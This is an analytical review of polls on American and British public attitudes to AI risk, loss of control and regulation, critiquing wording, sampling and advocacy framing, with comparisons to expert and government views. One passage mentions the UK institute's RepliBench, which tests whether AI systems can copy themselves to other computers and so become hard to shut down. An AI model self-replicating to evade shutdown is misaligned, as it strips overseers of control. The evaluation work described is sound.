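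Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated parts of YouGov's poll in April 2023 with 2,444 adults. It tried to make the question about a pause more neutral by saying that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, and by adding that other leaders disagreed. It found that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Support was 6 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's three results, but Rethink Priorities used a different panel and 20% of its respondents were neutral, so the new wording may not fully explain the difference.

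Its more useful criticism was that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they worry about it. Rethink Priorities asked about worry and probability separately. In its survey, 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Extinction from AI seemed at least moderately likely to 9% within 10 years and to 22% within 50. In YouGov's retest, which set no time limit, 44% had called it at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

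Polls that ask for a numerical probability have the same problem. In March 2023, Public First offered six answer ranges for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. That June, Rethink Priorities asked people to give their own percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that true beliefs must be much lower than 15%, since people rank several other risks above AI. That isn't conclusive, because someone could give all of these risks high probabilities. But the fifteenfold difference between the polls suggests that most people had no number in mind before they were asked.

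In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for the Centre for the Governance of AI and concluded that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They distinguished what people think about AI from what they feel and do, and found that pollsters mostly ask what people think. They also found too few good surveys that repeat the same questions over time, and too little use of validated measures (sets of questions that researchers have tested to make sure they measure what they are supposed to). These gaps make it hard to tell which of two conflicting polls is more accurate.

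### The alternative on offer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about government oversight of AI in eight ways. It reports support ranging from 59% to 78% and concludes that support persists however the question is framed. Support was highest when the question offered a choice between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation at all, which only 8% chose. It was lowest when respondents read a case for and a case against letting government experts test AI models for national-security risks before answering.

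These are different policies, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of the wording with real differences in what people want. The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments for several topics, but its full results give no group sizes for these eight questions, as they do for others that only some people saw. Apparently everyone answered all eight. If so, people who had just supported one kind of oversight may have felt they should support the next.

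AIPI's questions about data centres are a cleaner test, because one option, a ban on local data centres, stayed the same. When the alternative was to allow them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with AI safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the safeguards. The safeguards included job protections such as retraining, so some of the 47% may have cared more about jobs than about safety.

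A ban on building more powerful AI systems lost even more support. It won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against safety requirements. Depending on which result they cited, campaigners could truthfully report that most voters chose a ban or that only a fifth did. Neither figure measures how many voters want a ban, because a forced choice shows only which of two options people prefer. Still, voters put safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last for both data centres and AI systems, a consistent order that people answering at random would not produce.

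### Two claims in one statement

The AI Policy Institute got its strongest result on loss of control from a different kind of question. It asked voters to agree or disagree with a single statement that more powerful AI brings "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed.

Pollsters call this a double-barrelled question because it makes two claims but allows only one answer. People who think the risk is small but want Congress to look into it will probably agree, while people who are very afraid of losing control but think Congress would make things worse have no good answer. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how many voters believe the risk is serious.

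Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, probably raised the figure as well. AIPI included an opposing argument in most of its policy questions, but not in this one. The next two statements drew similar agreement, with 82% saying that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanting a guaranteed "off switch". Nearly everyone may hold these views, but acquiescence bias would produce the same pattern. AIPI could have tested for it by giving half the sample an opposite statement, such as "There is little risk of losing control of AI."

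Some of the agreement certainly did not reflect strong worry. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 77% agreed with the statement about Congress, but only 41% were more concerned than excited about AI. AIPI also asked about shared international safety standards, in a question that named "loss of human control" as one of the dangers but also gave the case against, and 55% were in favour and 26% opposed. That is a different policy, and some people may dislike international agreements for other reasons, but the result shows that support for action on loss of control can fall well below 84%.

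### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. As Rethink Priorities notes, Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Monmouth also interviewed by phone and offered fewer answer choices, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

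Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports a more direct test. In October 2025, 500 American adults said whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

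Second Raven goes too far in saying that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. Nobody assigned people to think about society, and those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up lost jobs or surveillance. Clearer Thinking, a website that studies reasoning and decisions, avoided this problem by asking the same people about both society and their own lives. It found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Questions about losing control of AI are always about society, so they should get more worried answers than questions about the AI that people use.

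### Charges of advocacy polling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of presenting Democratic Party messaging as a poll. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* criticises Blue Rose's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) for false choices, loaded language and selective presentation, though some of these criticisms are stronger than others.

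ITIF is right about the poll's purpose. The last slide of results compares how much different videos increase support for Democrats, and includes a sample script claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. This tests advertising and doesn't measure what people thought beforehand. ITIF also has a point about the question that made people choose between helping workers and helping technology companies, which Blue Rose reports as 58% to 20%, because a government could do both. But when ITIF quotes the question, it leaves out the best argument on the companies' side, that America would outcompete the rest of the world in AI.

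ITIF's charge that Blue Rose used loaded language doesn't hold up. ITIF says that Blue Rose first told respondents that the elite were using technology to "stack the deck", and then counted the 64% who agreed as confirmation. On the slides, that phrase is Blue Rose's commentary. The printed question asked whether things in America are "rigged for the elite" or mostly fair, and didn't mention technology. Blue Rose asked it in December 2025, in a separate survey from its questions about AI.

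ITIF also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and played down an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). Both results are on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF doesn't mention. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", rather than its "future development", only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. The printed answers to that question add up to 86%, so the slide probably leaves out a neutral option, which many of the optimists may have chosen instead.

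## Public support for regulation compared with the views of experts and governments

Large majorities in the United States and Britain want tighter rules for AI, and more than half of American AI experts worry that their government won't go far enough in regulating it. The US administration relies on voluntary promises from companies. In 2024, British ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, but they had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Some heads of AI companies now also want AI development to slow down.

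### What Americans want

The most useful figures come from pollsters that don't campaign on AI, such as AP-NORC. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, it asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People rated each aim separately, so the results don't show which aims they would give up for others.

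In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Other pollsters found similar shares saying "too fast" earlier in the year: 59% in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The wording varied, and 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, but the agreement suggests that the true share is about 6 in 10 and that the warnings of September 2026 didn't change this opinion much.

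The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults in the same week as the AP-NORC poll. Of these, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Asked to choose among four options for the pace of AI development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down.

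The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% answered "too little" in February and March, and 68% in June and July. Only 8% answered "too much" each time. The center interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, which allows a more precise comparison than two separate samples. Among them, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1, so there may have been no change. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points, far more than chance would explain.

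Some people who are enthusiastic about AI also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which covers the first round, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive" still said the government had done too little.

### What people would give up

People readily support a rule when the pollster mentions no drawback. For example, in 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. When it repeated the question in early 2023 in the United States and several European countries, 91% agreed. Hardly anyone would oppose careful management in general, and the question didn't specify who would do the managing or mention any drawbacks.

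Quinnipiac did mention a consequence of regulation, slower development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of the 86% probably saw a slowdown as another benefit. Asking whether people would still support regulation if it meant losing something they value would be a harder test.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question only partly tested the trade-off between caution and competition, because voters could choose care without accepting that China would get ahead. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar question in May 2026, when 80% put protecting the public interest first and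 19% put promoting innovation first.

Rutgers University found less support, with 59% saying AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% preferring minimal regulation to promote innovation. The other 16% took neither side, compared with about 1% in the Fox poll. "Strictly regulated" is also a stronger commitment than "protecting the public interest", which most opponents of regulation would say they want too.

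| Poll | What respondents could support | Cost or alternative stated | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Government keeping AI under human control | None | About 80% | Not comparable |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | More regulation ("too little" so far) | None | 68% | 8% ("too much") |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
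| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach | Rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Rutgers University, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

Support for regulation is high in all of these polls, but none of them shows how much people would give up for safety. Respondents were not asked whether they would accept more expensive services, a delay in developing a cancer treatment, or China taking the lead in AI.

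The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, published a survey in October 2025 in which nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That figure looks reasonable, since it is close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to slow down or stop. But just under two thirds of the institute's respondents also supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, about twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop.

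The shares supporting each policy in the Future of Life Institute's survey add up to well over 100%, so many people must have supported both. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one, so only that poll shows how many people prefer stopping to slowing down.

Detailed proposals can also be popular. Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 78% of respondents, including 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, would require new AI programs to pass a government-designed test. But these proposals deal mainly with failures of ordinary software. The questionnaire for Program for Public Consultation (2025) introduced its proposals with examples of AI programs that had broken regulations, given wrong information or treated groups unfairly.

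### Doubts about the government

Most Americans doubt that the government will regulate AI well. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked whether government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and 47% said it probably would not while 20% said it certainly would not. In January, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

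Some people in these polls think the government could regulate AI but won't, which is a reason to put more pressure on it. Others think it would try and fail, which is a reason to be wary of giving it more power. CBS's question doesn't separate the two views. Fox asked about the ability to regulate AI, which is closer to the second view, but a voter who thinks politicians are too friendly with the industry might also say they can't regulate AI properly.

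Party loyalty explains some of the doubt. In the CBS poll, 80% of Democrats expected government policy to fall short, compared with 47% of Republicans. Democrats are also more likely to want regulation, so many of them probably distrust the Trump administration rather than regulation itself. In Fox's polls, confidence was 39% in 2023, under President Biden, and 36% in 2026, under President Trump. The 3-point drop could easily be chance, though RealClearPolling describes it as growing doubt. Doubt was widespread under both presidents, but the doubters may have been different people.

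Trump's ratings on AI are poor. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved and 31% approved. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 57% thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well. About a fifth of the UMass respondents gave neither answer, which probably accounts for most of the difference between the two polls. The Democrats don't benefit much, as 23% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party.

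Despite low confidence in government, voters in the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, AIPI (2026), preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. However, when Fox asked in May who should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation, 54% named the technology industry and 51% the federal government. People could name both, and those who named the industry did not necessarily trust it.

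### British support for rules

British surveys also find strong support for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, surveyed about 3,500 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

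The 88% result is relevant to loss of control because it concerns a power to intervene, but "serious harm" could just as well come from a faulty medical program. The wording is also hard to disagree with, since few people would say that a regulator should have to leave a seriously harmful product on sale.

YouGov asked more directly about advanced AI in a January 2025 poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It found that 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Even in a campaign group's poll, many people who wanted proof of safety did not favour a ban.

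### What experts and officials think

For its April 2025 report, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The adults came from Pew's probability panel. The experts were US residents who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. No complete list of AI experts exists, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

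The experts were far more optimistic than the public. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11%. Fewer experts expected job losses, at 39% compared with 64% of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to work on it and often earn a living from it, so better information doesn't fully explain their optimism.

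The public and AI experts gave similar answers about regulation. When Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI, 58% of the public and 56% of experts said not far enough. Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This similarity counts against the idea that people want regulation only because they don't understand AI. But the question covered every kind of regulation, so an expert worried about biased hiring software would give the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI.

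*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which randomly chosen groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI. The experts' answers show the conjunction fallacy, as those of YouGov's respondents did in 2023, so their figures should also be read with the question's wording in mind.

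There is less evidence about politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys, after ChatGPT came out. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. However, local officials don't decide national policy, and the surveys predate Trump's second term, so they can't show what members of Congress think now.

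### The American and British governments

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would gain an advantage. If American companies slowed and Chinese ones didn't, the most powerful systems would eventually be Chinese, and the world would not necessarily be safer. He has also made AI central to an economic programme of investment and new jobs. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

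The administration's allies also suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by supporting safety tests that a large company can afford and a start-up can't. It is reasonable to check any bill for this, but the fact that a company would benefit from a rule doesn't show that the danger is invented, because the rule may also be necessary.

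On 29 September 2026, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the companies' executives accepted outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules. Quinnipiac published its poll the next day. Its respondents also wanted independent standards, but as a requirement rather than a voluntary promise, which a company can abandon when it becomes expensive.

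Americans care about staying ahead of China in AI, though perhaps less than the president does. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of respondents thought it was important. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. As Claims Journal notes, Quinnipiac's results don't show how people rank staying ahead of China against safety. Fox's December poll suggests that most would put caution first, but its wording made caution seem to have few drawbacks.

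The British government has taken AI security seriously while also courting AI companies to promote economic growth. In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it then delayed the legislation. In February 2025, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than bias or freedom of speech.

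Although those examples all concern misuse, the institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without help, an ability that could make them hard to shut down. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. Britain funds research on the danger, but by the end of 2025 it hadn't passed a law requiring companies to act on the results.

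### Company leaders who want to slow down

Fortune reports that by autumn 2026, leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to slow development of such models and called for stricter safeguards. The public largely agrees with these leaders, although they are among the people it trusts least.

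Agreement on slowing down may be shallow. A chief executive can want all companies to slow down together but refuse to do so alone, because a competitor would take the lead. That is a good reason to want binding rules, and also a reason for anyone worried about regulatory capture to read the proposed rules carefully. Public support for "slowing down" doesn't settle who would have to slow down, for how long, or who would check.

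### How much weight the polls deserve

The best case for following the polls is that the central decision is partly about values. Experts can estimate the chance of losing control, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept in return for faster progress. The people who would bear that risk have given fairly consistent answers to several pollsters with no stake in the result, and majorities of both parties agree. Experts' own estimates are also high enough that the public's concern can't be dismissed as baseless.

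The strongest reason to discount the polls is that people approved of a general aim without seeing a specific law or its costs. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that only 16% named AI as a policy priority, although that share had more than doubled since December. Many supporters of regulation may also have dangers other than losing control of AI in mind. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, conducted on Ipsos's probability panel, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

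The second argument is a good reason not to treat 86% support for safety standards as 86% support for any particular bill. It is a weaker reason for doing nothing, since only 9% opposed the standards and only 8% of Annenberg's respondents thought the government had regulated too much. People agree much less on some of the details. Preventing a loss of control may require countries to act together, but voters were almost evenly split when Fox asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%).
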